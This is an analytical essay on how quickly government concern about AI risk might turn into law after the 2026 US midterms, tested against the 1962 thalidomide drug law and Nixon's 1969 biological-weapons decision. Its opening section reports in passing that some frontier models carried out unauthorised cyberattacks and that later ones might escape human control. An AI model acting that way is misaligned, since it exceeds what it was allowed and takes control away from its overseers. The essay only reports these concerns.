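# How quickly government concern about AI risk can shift after an election

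## What it means for government concern to shift, and how to time it

Governments sometimes change their view of a technology within a few years, or even a few months. Ministers start warning of a danger they once dismissed, or a legislature passes a bill after letting earlier ones die. An election can cause this by replacing the people in office, but an accident or a warning can also change the minds of those already there. Anyone who wants a technology regulated or left alone has to judge how fast officials' views can change and how long the chance to act will last.

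That judgement became pressing for artificial intelligence in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, counted at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The fear behind interest in AI law is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a growing worry that later ones could escape human control. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a strict federal law on such models in early 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns companies that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

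That dispute is about votes and vetoes, and its outcome will be known once the relevant dates pass. It is less clear what either outcome would show about government concern, because "shift" can mean a change in what officials talk about, what they say they believe, or what the law requires.

### Problems, solutions and politics

Students of sudden policy change have a ready vocabulary in the work of John Kingdon, an American political scientist, who set out the multiple streams framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon built it, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, for conditions of ambiguity, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI is an easy example. After industry leaders issued a run of grim warnings in September 2026, the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for Congress to act at once on slowing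 things down, while Speaker Mike Johnson answered that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. (WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), a public-radio report, carries both remarks.)

Kingdon started from a model of organisations with the unflattering name "garbage can", in which problems, solutions and people drift about separately and decisions happen where they collide. He kept the separateness and reduced the contents to three streams, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines roughly as follows:

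- The problem stream is where people come to see a condition as something that government ought to fix. Complaints about an existing programme can do this, and so can a major event.
- The policy stream holds the proposals. Analysts and experts draft them and argue over them, often before anyone in power has asked, and the workable ones last.
- The politics stream is the political environment: elections, the public mood, pressure from interest groups, who holds which office.

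Each stream changes at its own pace. A policy window is the limited period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political willingness coincide. Kingdon thought significant changes in what government takes up happen in these periods.

A near miss from 2026 shows the mechanism. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and the two negotiated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A proposal existed and plenty of people already saw a problem, but political support was missing. Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and that House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

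Obernolte was acting as what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, a person who spends time and reputation promoting a solution and waits for a chance to get it through. An older example is Abe Bergman, a physician who helped bring about the regulation of flammable children's sleepwear. The entrepreneur joins the streams by persuading officials that the proposal solves the problem and that now is the time to act. Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, quotes the researchers Winkel and Leipold, who say that advocates must prepare the arguments linking problem to proposal before the window opens. An entrepreneur who misses one chance can carry the proposal to the next. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, since the midterms and may go ahead without him.

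Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that the framework leaves unclear who the actors in each stream are and how they deal with one another. A bigger weakness for timing a shift is that it contains no durations, so it works as a checklist of what has to be in place but is little help in predicting when the shift will happen. One can also fit it to almost any law after the fact, by taking the law's passage as proof that the streams met.

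### What opens a window and what shuts it

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws officials and the public to a problem at the same moment, and nobody can plan when one will happen. In 2026, AI-driven cyberattacks were such an event. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links that autumn's proposals from both parties to growing concern, after several high-profile incidents, that developers were losing control of their models.

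Kingdon counted elections among the predictable openings because their dates are known in advance. That gives advocates time to prepare, but elections matter more because they change who holds office. SuperSummary's study guide to Kingdon's book describes turnover of key personnel as one of the most powerful forces on the agenda. New committee chairs choose the hearings, and newly elected members have no record of inaction to defend. In a 1985 review of the book, the political scientist Roger Cobb found predictable openings hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which policy comes out of something as random as a garbage can. A reasonable reply is that the election fixes only when the politics change, and it is still partly luck whether a pressing problem and a finished proposal are at hand that day.

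*Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, lists several mundane reasons that policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The last is a risk for a majority with too many ideas. A month before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) were already describing many rival Democratic proposals in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

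Elections both create and end opportunities to make policy. A politician who wants to campaign on an issue has a reason not to settle it beforehand, since a compromise makes it less contentious. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) used this reasoning in January 2026 to forecast when AI policy could pass. He expected deadlock until the midterms, a brief opening once the new Congress sat, and then deadlock again from around late 2027, as candidates began positioning themselves for the presidential primaries. On that timetable, the opening lasts less than a year of a two-year term.

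The Senate went through a compressed version of this in September 2026. On the 10th, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that dire warnings from a researcher resigning from the AI developer Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers, and that a bill being prepared by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) described the pre-election window as essentially shut in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. By the 29th, nineteen days after the first report, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

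### Attention, concern and binding action

Did government concern shift in those nineteen days? The answer depends on which of three things one measures.

Attention is how much of a government's or legislature's time an issue takes, and it can be measured by counting speeches, hearings, witnesses or bills. It can rise without producing new laws. Members of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) introduced more than 150 AI-related bills, none of which became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026), a policy proposal that cites the Brennan Center's bill tracker. The count also doesn't show what the sponsors feared, because it includes bills to promote AI as well as bills to restrain it.

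Concern is what officials say they believe about a danger, whether or not they act on it. In the September remarks that WYSO carried, Johnson called AI serious and said it had to be done safely. He then told the laboratories to regulate themselves. No law backed his remarks, and Congress had almost no time to pass one because most members left town that week until after the election.

Binding action means a law, order, treaty or enforced rule that constrains someone. Speeches and voluntary pledges do not qualify, including the accord that AP describes, which the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Binding action can also come without any fear of AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues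 place the rule amid a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China. The rule constrains companies, but an official could support it while believing that the models themselves are safe.

Concern is the hardest of the three to observe, because officials have reasons to say things they do not believe and to sign measures on risks that do not worry them. In Kingdon's politics stream, people build agreement more by bargaining than by persuasion. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong AI law because he hates losing and may dismiss the advisers who gave him bad advice. Leicht had suggested a different motive, that vetoing a bill with rare consensus in Congress would damage Vice President Vance's run for president. Neither account has the president changing his beliefs about AI, so his signature would be good evidence of political calculation but rather weak evidence of concern.

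### The fast view and the slow view

On the fast view, concern can turn into binding action within months of an election or a shock. On the slow view, institutions, vetoes and competing issues delay or dissolve most such shifts. Sensible people use both lines of reasoning. Leicht's brief window, for example, opens quickly and has a definite end. National Law Review expects hearings and document requests early in 2027 and, quite possibly, gridlock on legislation.

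At its strongest, the fast view does not require officials to change their minds, which people seldom do quickly. Voters replace some of them, and the rest find that doing nothing has become expensive. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht argues that once polling after the midterms shows how much voters cared, neither party will feel able to enter another campaign empty-handed. Specialists have already drafted the proposals, so the long stretch between recognising a problem and having a text to vote on shrinks. Lukewarm opponents give way, because standing against a popular law costs them more than the law would. A shock can speed all of this up. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points to the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after each of which a commission helped Washington rethink the role of government at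 unusual speed. (Commissions recommend and do not bind, so her examples support fast consensus better than they support fast law.)

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party cannot wait until 2028. This is a claim about what the party should do rather than a forecast, and it can be right even if government concern shifts slowly.

The slow view rests on how many people have to agree. A law must pass through several bodies, any of which can stop it, and an election rarely replaces them all. In Washington, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026). Even after a landslide, the winning party can still need votes from the losing one. In the months after the election, the winners discover that they disagree, and committee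 chairs defend their territory; some were already lobbying against a select panel on AI in November 2026. The industry offers voluntary measures that make the problem look handled. Attention may also fade on its own, in what scholars call the issue-attention cycle. Social media is the precedent that AI advocates fear most. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, notes that the debate after the 2016 election never produced meaningful regulation from Congress and left the platforms mainly to judges and juries.

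The two lines of reasoning differ largely over whether an election is enough to shift government concern. National Law Review says comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach without a major AI incident. Someone who expects such an incident soon could accept every premise of the slow view and still forecast a law within months. Some of the disagreement also disappears once each side specifies what it is timing, since hearings can multiply in weeks while a statute takes years.

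### Five entries for each case

To compare a drug law of the 1960s with an AI bill of the 2020s, one needs the same few facts about both.

| Entry | What counts | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the term | The day the new government or legislature takes office | Counting from election day, when the winners can promise but not yet legislate |
| Trigger | The event or argument that officials cite, or that the record places just before the change | Choosing the most dramatic event in hindsight |
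| First stated change | The first dated statement in which an official with power departs from an earlier position | Treating a lifelong critic's latest speech as a change |
| First binding act | The first law, order, treaty or enforced rule | Counting pledges, commissions or bills |
| Whether it lasted | Whether the act and the concern survived later pressure or a change of government | Stopping the story at the signing ceremony |

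A strict test helps in dating the first binding act. In a question about whether the United States would regulate AI before 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted only a bill that passed both chambers, became law by the president's signature or a veto override, and explicitly regulated AI systems, models or development. The test needs broader wording to cover other countries and other instruments, but it should be just as strict.

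The intervals between entries matter more than the dates. The time from the start of the term to the first stated change shows how far into office concern arrives, and the time from the trigger to the first binding act shows how long the opportunity to act had to last. In the case of the September 2026 talks, the Congress had sat since January 2025, the resigning researcher's warnings came in early September 2026, reports of a change among lawmakers followed by the 10th, and no binding act resulted before the talks stalled. Concern therefore shifted within days of the trigger, but twenty months into the term. Treating the earlier cyberattacks as the trigger would give a different interval, so a case history has to explain its choice of trigger.

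### The cases that nobody remembers

Cases become famous because government policy changed, so estimates of timing based on them suffer from selection bias. Suppose ten warnings about new technologies reach a legislature, and two of them lead to a law within a year. If historians write only about those two, readers will conclude that laws arrive in under a year, when only one warning in five led to a law that quickly. Successful cases can show how fast a shift happens when it succeeds, but not how likely it is to succeed.

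A usable set of cases therefore needs to include failures. This one includes the 1970s debate over genetic engineering in the US Congress, where concern rose and then faded, and Britain's recent handling of AI, where a promised law did not arrive. For both, the date of the expected binding law should be entered as "none in the period", because dropping cases without a date would bring back the bias towards those where a law followed. Even with these two failures, the set is not representative. It leans towards cases where concern shifted, and it is far too small to give odds for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. It can give a range of speeds and allow a comparison between the conditions where a law followed and those where none did.

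## US drug safety law after thalidomide, 1959 to 1962

On 10 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, named after Senator Estes Kefauver and Congressman Oren Harris. The law required drug companies to prove that a new medicine works before selling it in the United States. Since 1938 they had needed to show only that it was safe. Kennedy signed the law 87 days after a newspaper story told Americans how narrowly they had escaped an epidemic of birth defects, which makes it a strong example for the view that government concern can shift quickly. But Kefauver had started work on the drug industry almost three years earlier, for reasons unrelated to birth defects.

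### A bill about prices

Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, opened hearings on drug companies' prices in December 1959. In *Allied Against Reform*, the historian Dominique Tobbell traces the industry's troubles in Washington to 1956, when the Federal Trade Commission began looking into the price of antibiotics. The commission later accused five firms of trying to keep the price of one antibiotic, tetracycline, artificially rigid. Kefauver believed that patients paid too much and that extravagant advertising misled them, according to John Swann, a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose account appears in an anniversary article from the agency.

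His bill, S. 1552, therefore covered patents as well as the quality of medicines. One provision, compulsory licensing, would have required the owner of a patented drug to let competitors produce it. Under another, the decision to grant a patent on a slightly altered version of an existing drug would have depended partly on whether the alteration helped patients.

Both provisions were in trouble by the spring of 1962, as President Kennedy's *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962) shows. Kennedy sent it in April to James Eastland, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. Members of the patents subcommittee had decided that compulsory licensing needed more study. An earlier draft of the bill had given the health department the final word on whether an altered drug was an improvement, but the April version made its judgment only advisory. Kennedy fought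 for neither provision and asked only that the licensing question not delay the rest of the bill.

Three months before the scandal, the president was already pressing for a stronger safety law. He wrote that companies should have to report adverse effects and that the government should be able to withdraw a drug if there was substantial doubt about its safety or efficacy.

### The near miss

Thalidomide was a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries under various names. They advertised it as completely safe until its withdrawal in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, a scientific review. Late that month, German reports linked it to a wave of babies born with severely shortened or missing limbs. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected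 children worldwide at more than 10,000.

Thalidomide's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency less than a month earlier. By law, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA acted to stop it. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more. She held the drug up for 19 months while company officials disparaged her as a nitpicker, according to the Bangor Daily News obituary *Frances O. Kelsey, FDA scientist who raised concerns about thalidomide, dies* (2015). The obituary adds that investigators and health authorities in several countries also played an important part in uncovering the hazard.

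Her refusal stopped the drug's sale but not its use. A company could legally give doctors an unapproved drug for trials, and Merrell had done so on a large scale. Time's *Medicine* column on the disaster reported the company's own figure of 1,231 doctors, up from an earlier estimate of about 100. In *Thalidomide*, a letter to his Arizona constituents, Congressman Udall (1962) gave figures of 1,248 doctors and more than 15,000 women, and pointed out that none of this was illegal. An FDA survey found that 3,879 women of child-bearing age had received the drug and that nine of them had given birth to a malformed child. Later accounts, including WETA's, give 17 American cases.

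Most Americans learned of this from the Washington Post. On 15 July 1962, Morton Mintz told Kelsey's story on its front page, under a headline that called her a heroine.

### From the front page to the signature

Four days after the story, the Judiciary Committee still sent the Senate a version of the bill that Kefauver and some of his colleagues criticised as too weak. Kennedy publicly sided with them on 1 August. He opened his news conference with thalidomide, said that the committee's bill "does not go far enough", and recommended the administration's own bill, which Harris had introduced in the House (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). By then nearly 200 FDA staff were searching for leftover stocks of the drug, and that same day House and Senate negotiators agreed to increase the agency's staff by a quarter.

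Two days later, the president sent Eastland amendments to strengthen the bill, with a covering note, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962). The committee issued a second report, with additional amendments, on 21 August, and the Senate passed the bill on 23 August. According to the headlines on a New York Times report, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, this was a victory for Kefauver, but he lost his bid for a provision to lower prices. On 4 October the House approved the final text by 347 votes to none, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*.

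Most of what Congress passed predated the thalidomide scandal. The description of the final provisions below comes from a history of food and drug law by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress.

| Proposal | Where it stood before August 1962 | In the signed law? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | The bill had provisions on effectiveness by April | Yes, by "substantial evidence" |
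| Reports of adverse effects | Kennedy requested them in April | Yes |
| Withdrawal of a drug over doubts about safety or efficacy | Kennedy requested it in April | Yes |
| Immediate suspension of a dangerous drug | In Harris's bill, missing from the Senate committee's | Yes |
| Animal tests before human trials | Absent from Kennedy's April letter | Yes |
| Informed consent from people in trials | Absent from Kennedy's April letter | Yes, with exceptions |
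| Compulsory licensing of patents | Set aside for study by April | No |

The law also ended automatic approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not responded. Companies had to register their factories and open them to inspection at least every two years. Advertisements to doctors had to describe side effects and print a drug's common name in type at least half as large as the brand name. The common-name rule was one of the few traces of Kefauver's original interest in competition. Time's *Medicine* (1962) report on the signing predicted that the law would not lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents.

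### Did the crisis cause the law?

Time magazine credited the national shock over thalidomide, and explicitly not Kefauver's three-year investigation, with getting the law passed. Tobbell, writing much later with access to the archives, describes the bill as "all but dead" until the news from Europe arrived. Clarke's *50 Years*, on the FDA's website, goes further and suggests that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen. Kelsey could not have played that part, because the bill was already before the Senate when her work was still unknown to the public.

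If the scandal had happened without the hearings, a frightened Congress would still have wanted a law. The administration could have drafted one, because Kennedy's April requests drew on the FDA's long experience of enforcing the old act. The law would probably have tightened control of drug trials and let the government pull a dangerous drug at once, since thalidomide had exposed those gaps. It is less clear that it would have required proof of efficacy. The FDA considered the lack of that requirement a defect in the old act, so officials might have quietly included it. But they would have been asking Congress to accept a large new burden on industry without a public record to justify it.

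The hearings also saved time. When Kennedy asked for additions in April, he argued that the subcommittee had already covered their subject matter, and promised that any further proposals would not need new hearings. By August, Congress had been hearing the arguments for two and a half years and had a bill to amend.

The best evidence of what the hearings would have achieved without the scandal is the committee's version of the bill from 19 July, which suggests that Congress was heading for a weaker law or none. Most of its text probably predates the Post story, since a committee rarely prepares a bill in four days. Tobbell points out that the drug laws of 1906 and 1938 had also needed a public outcry. A bill was already pending in the later case too, but the 1938 act passed only after 107 people had died from taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide.

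The thalidomide shock best explains why a strong law passed in 1962, and the hearings explain much of its content and why it could be drafted in weeks. FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, likewise says that the law derived largely from the hearings and that a narrowly averted disaster compelled its passage. The two causes may not have been independent. Discover reports a rumour that somebody leaked the story to the Post. If the leak came from Kefauver's side, they helped to create the shock as well as to prepare for it.

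### How fast was it?

The 87 days are counted from the Post story, on the assumption that it was the trigger. Counting from the end of November 1961, when German reports tied thalidomide to birth defects, gives more than ten months. For most of that time the news had little visible effect on the bill. Kennedy's April letter, which is entirely about drug safety and drug marketing, never mentions thalidomide. The catastrophe in Europe evidently moved Washington less than the discovery that it had almost happened in the United States. Mintz's article was not the only influence. Udall also cited Sherri Finkbine, an Arizona woman whose search for an abortion after taking the drug was in the news that summer.

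Kennedy and the 87th Congress had taken office in January 1961, so the story broke about eighteen months into their terms and the law came at about twenty-one. An election did not cause this shift. It is also hard to find an official who changed his mind. Kefauver had long criticized the industry, and Kennedy had been asking for a tougher law since March 1962. The clearest reversal was the Judiciary Committee's, which issued its second report 33 days after its first. Time's explanation was that leaders in both chambers feared public anguish would turn into indignation. This was a fear of how voters would react, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that every senator had come to worry about drug safety.

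### Twenty-seven days before the midterms

Kennedy signed the law less than four weeks before the elections of 6 November 1962, so legislatures do not always stop acting as elections approach. This Congress did not hurry everything. At the August news conference, Kennedy complained that a Senate committee had only just finished with a tax bill he had recommended eighteen months earlier.

Saving an issue for the campaign works only if someone is willing to take the other side. In the autumn of 1962, nobody wanted to explain to voters why drug companies should be free to test sedatives on pregnant women without the women's knowledge. The industry's defenders did have a respectable case against compulsory licensing, and Congress left the price measures out of the law. An approaching election may therefore speed up measures that nobody is willing to oppose publicly, while removing those that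 still have open opponents. One law cannot establish that as a rule, but it would explain why the Senate's AI talks failed in September 2026, when politicians could still oppose new limits openly.

### A safety failure and an efficacy law

The 1962 law is best known for requiring proof that a drug works, a test thalidomide would probably have passed. It was very effective as a sedative and against nausea, but it damaged unborn children. The 1938 law already required proof of safety, and Kelsey had used that requirement to keep the drug off the US market.

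Critics have emphasized this mismatch. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy and have since caused deaths by discouraging new drugs. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* describes the law as regulatory panic. It notes that pregnant rats and mice given thalidomide do not bear deformed young, so tests on the most common laboratory animals would have missed the danger.

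Hooper and Henderson are right about efficacy but too sweeping about the rest. American women received thalidomide through loosely supervised trials, and the new rules on trial records, consent and prior testing dealt directly with such trials. Their estimate of the lives lost also depends on how many useful drugs companies would have developed under the old law, which nobody can observe.

Defenders reply that safety and efficacy cannot be separated. An FDA history holds that no drug is truly safe unless it also works, because every drug carries some risk. The agency's commissioner, George Larrick, later testified that it had reasoned this way since 1938 about dangerous drugs for grave diseases, weighing their benefits when deciding whether they were safe enough. This is a good argument for an efficacy rule, but it would have been just as good without thalidomide. The simpler explanation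 for the mismatch is that the bill already included an effectiveness provision when the crisis came. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, similarly warns that focusing on one notorious drug can hide an institutional history that began long before it.

The new powers lasted, but the industry helped to hold off further reform. Tobbell shows how drug companies allied themselves with academic physicians, who also disliked government interference, and set up an expert board to advise officials on drug policy. Prices and profits stayed high through the 1970s. The law also made the FDA review the efficacy of drugs it had approved only for safety between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

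## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

Richard Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme on his own authority, whereas Kefauver had needed majorities in both chambers of Congress and a president's signature. On 25 November 1969, 309 days after his inauguration, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would dispose of its stocks and would confine its research to defence. No epidemic or near miss had forced the decision, which came out of an internal review that year. The case is therefore a good test of how fast a new administration can change policy when it doesn't need a vote in Congress.

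### From Laird's letter to the announcement

Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary and a former congressman, asked for the review. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and "our public posture", according to the editors' notes to Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969). Four weeks later, Kissinger issued the memorandum, which ordered the agencies to study the subject. Most of the other dates below come from two guides to the declassified papers: the State Department's Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, and Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), from the National Security Archive, a research group.

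| Date in 1969 | Days since inauguration | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 100 | Laird asks for a review |
| 28 May | 128 | Kissinger orders the study, due on 5 September |
| 22 October | 275 | Nixon's science adviser urges Kissinger to end the offensive programme |
| 30 October | 283 | A committee under Kissinger sends the agencies' paper back for changes |
| 10 November | 294 | The agencies submit the final paper |
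| 18 November | 302 | Nixon discusses it with the National Security Council |
| 25 November | 309 | Nixon signs off on the decision and announces it |

Laird's own department delayed the study. He had told his staff he wanted to be consulted on the drafts, but by September officials were writing to Kissinger about the Pentagon's late contribution, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. Diplomacy added some urgency. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that summer, and the Soviet Union had submitted its own proposal to the UN General Assembly. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the US government still had no position.

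The government had very little established policy on biological weapons to abandon, and officials had not recently had to justify the programme they inherited. In October the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, wrote that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. In his announcement, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said the last comparable review had taken place more than 15 years earlier.

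### Sheep, trains and Okinawa

Outsiders began asking the government to justify its chemical and biological weapons programmes in 1968. That March, nerve agent drifted from an open-air test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep died in nearby valleys. The journalist Seymour Hersh published a book on the programmes the same year. Early in 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began pressing the Army for answers after seeing a television documentary. Members of Congress soon also objected to an Army plan to carry old chemical munitions across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic.

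The Pentagon was on the defensive before Laird wrote his letter. Its position paper on the weapons, which went into the Congressional Record on 21 April, opened by noting the increased "comment and conjecture" of recent weeks. In June a House committee questioned a Pentagon official about the programmes and added the paper to its own record, according to the transcript in U.S. Congress' *Defense Appropriations, Chem and Bio* (1969). On 8 July, nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, the Japanese island the United States still governed. About two dozen people needed medical attention, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story ten days later.

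The Okinawa leak cannot have prompted the review, because Kissinger had ordered it almost six weeks earlier. The Dugway accident came before the review, but it happened under President Lyndon Johnson, who did not change the policy. Both accidents are also hard to treat as focusing events because they involved chemical weapons, and Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept the nerve agents.

Congress responded to the accidents by limiting the testing, transport and disposal of chemical and biological weapons. These limits became law on 19 November, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The statute was therefore the first binding act on the subject in 1969, six days before the president's order.

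### A colleague from Harvard

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. He helped organise a petition in which some 5,000 scientists asked Johnson to review the policy. After January 1969 his former Harvard colleague Kissinger was running the NSC staff, and Meselson could send papers straight to him. That September he also privately circulated a thirteen-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using poison gas or germs in war that the United States had signed but never ratified. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the paper among the key documents.

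Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons gains almost nothing from biological weapons, because it can already threaten an attacker with devastation, but that a country without nuclear weapons might gain a great deal. Biological weapons cost far less than nuclear ones, and American research would teach other governments how to use them and make them look worth having. The United States was therefore paying to develop a weapon whose spread would mainly endanger itself.

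In a memorandum sent to Nixon the day before the NSC met, Kissinger recommended keeping only defensive research, with just enough offensive work to guard against surprise. He argued, among other things, that nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic germ attack and that biological weapons were hard to control. Mauroni (2014) reprinted the memorandum and the meeting's minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The point about cheap copies does not appear in the memorandum, the agencies' lists of pros and cons for biological weapons, or the minutes. It may have persuaded Kissinger in private, but there is no sign in these documents that it persuaded anyone else.

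Other scientists also gave this advice. The President's Science Advisory Committee had finished a study that summer, and in October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger its conclusions that the United States should renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Nixon announced very nearly the same policy. Meselson's access let him put a clear argument in front of the right official early on, but because the science advisers were saying much the same, this case alone cannot show how much his briefings affected the decision.

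### Fifteen people in the Cabinet Room

Nixon opened the meeting of 18 November by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and one "about which we have little real knowledge". By then every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) favoured keeping only a defensive research programme.

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the weapons. The stockpile amounted to pounds, not tons, and agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but if it closed, reopening it would take two to three years. He thought it would be a catastrophe to suffer a germ attack and have no way to respond.

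DuBridge doubted that retaliating with biological weapons would be much use, since an infection might take two weeks to show itself and retaliation another two, and nobody knew how the disease would spread. This was partly a judgement about untried weapons, but a footnote in the agencies' paper cited tests suggesting that armies could control the effects in anything short of a strategic attack. The military could also imagine using incapacitating germs, meant to sicken people without killing them, before an amphibious landing. Kissinger was unimpressed with the existing incapacitants, remarking that "what we have is lethal to anyone without two nurses." Using them before a landing would also have meant using them first, which most nations would have considered illegal.

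Later in the meeting, Wheeler gave way. He said the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. The discussion lasted 103 minutes, and most of it concerned nerve gas, tear gas, herbicides and the Geneva Protocol.

One reason Laird wanted to give up biological weapons was that it would make chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence, easier to defend. He complained that people who opposed biological weapons also criticized chemical ones. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), accordingly began by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare". It kept the lethal chemical stockpile for retaliation and renounced the first use of incapacitating chemicals. The renunciation did not cover tear gas and herbicides,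 which American forces were using in Vietnam.

### Usefulness, publicity and fear

DuBridge had told Kissinger that a decision to end the programme would need a lot of publicity to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". At the meeting, Laird complained that the agencies' paper had no public relations plan. Nixon agreed that it was not a good paper and asked for a positive statement in time for the Monday newspapers. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon wanted White House staff to be told that Johnson could not have achieved this, and thought this would give "our house liberals something to think about".

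Publicity alone does not explain Nixon's decision, although looking like a peacemaker had an obvious attraction during the Vietnam War. A president guided only by publicity would have started with tear gas and herbicides, which critics could see the Army using. Nixon kept both, and in December DuBridge was still asking for a policy that would answer those critics.

Low military value best explains which weapons Nixon gave up, since he let the armed forces keep everything they were using or strongly wanted. Publicity, starting with Laird's worry over public posture, better explains the timing and why Nixon made a show of the announcement. The scientists supplied the reasons, and without them the Pentagon might have settled for a smaller biological programme and better public relations.

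There is much less evidence that Nixon had become afraid of biological weapons. His public statement warned that they might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. In the minutes, only DuBridge mentions epidemics, as one of several unknowns. Nixon's remarks are about presentation, tear gas, the Geneva Protocol and treating chemical and biological weapons separately. The statement and the binding order came on the same day, so the case does not show concern growing into action over time.

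### Why it took ten months

The obvious explanation for the speed is that few people had to agree. Nixon briefed selected members of Congress at a White House breakfast on the day of the announcement, after the decision had been made. Only the Joint Chiefs held out, and the programme they were giving up was small, with stocks measured in pounds. The election also helped by bringing in a defense secretary who wanted to be rid of the issue and a president with no record on it to defend.

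The renunciation would have taken longer if more people or institutions had been able to veto it, as another promise in the same announcement shows. Nixon said he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. His government maintained that the treaty did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and in July 1970 Kissinger was still advising him on how to tell the Senate this without provoking a fight. The Senate did not approve the protocol until December 1974, and President Gerald Ford ratified it the next month, more than five years after Nixon's announcement.

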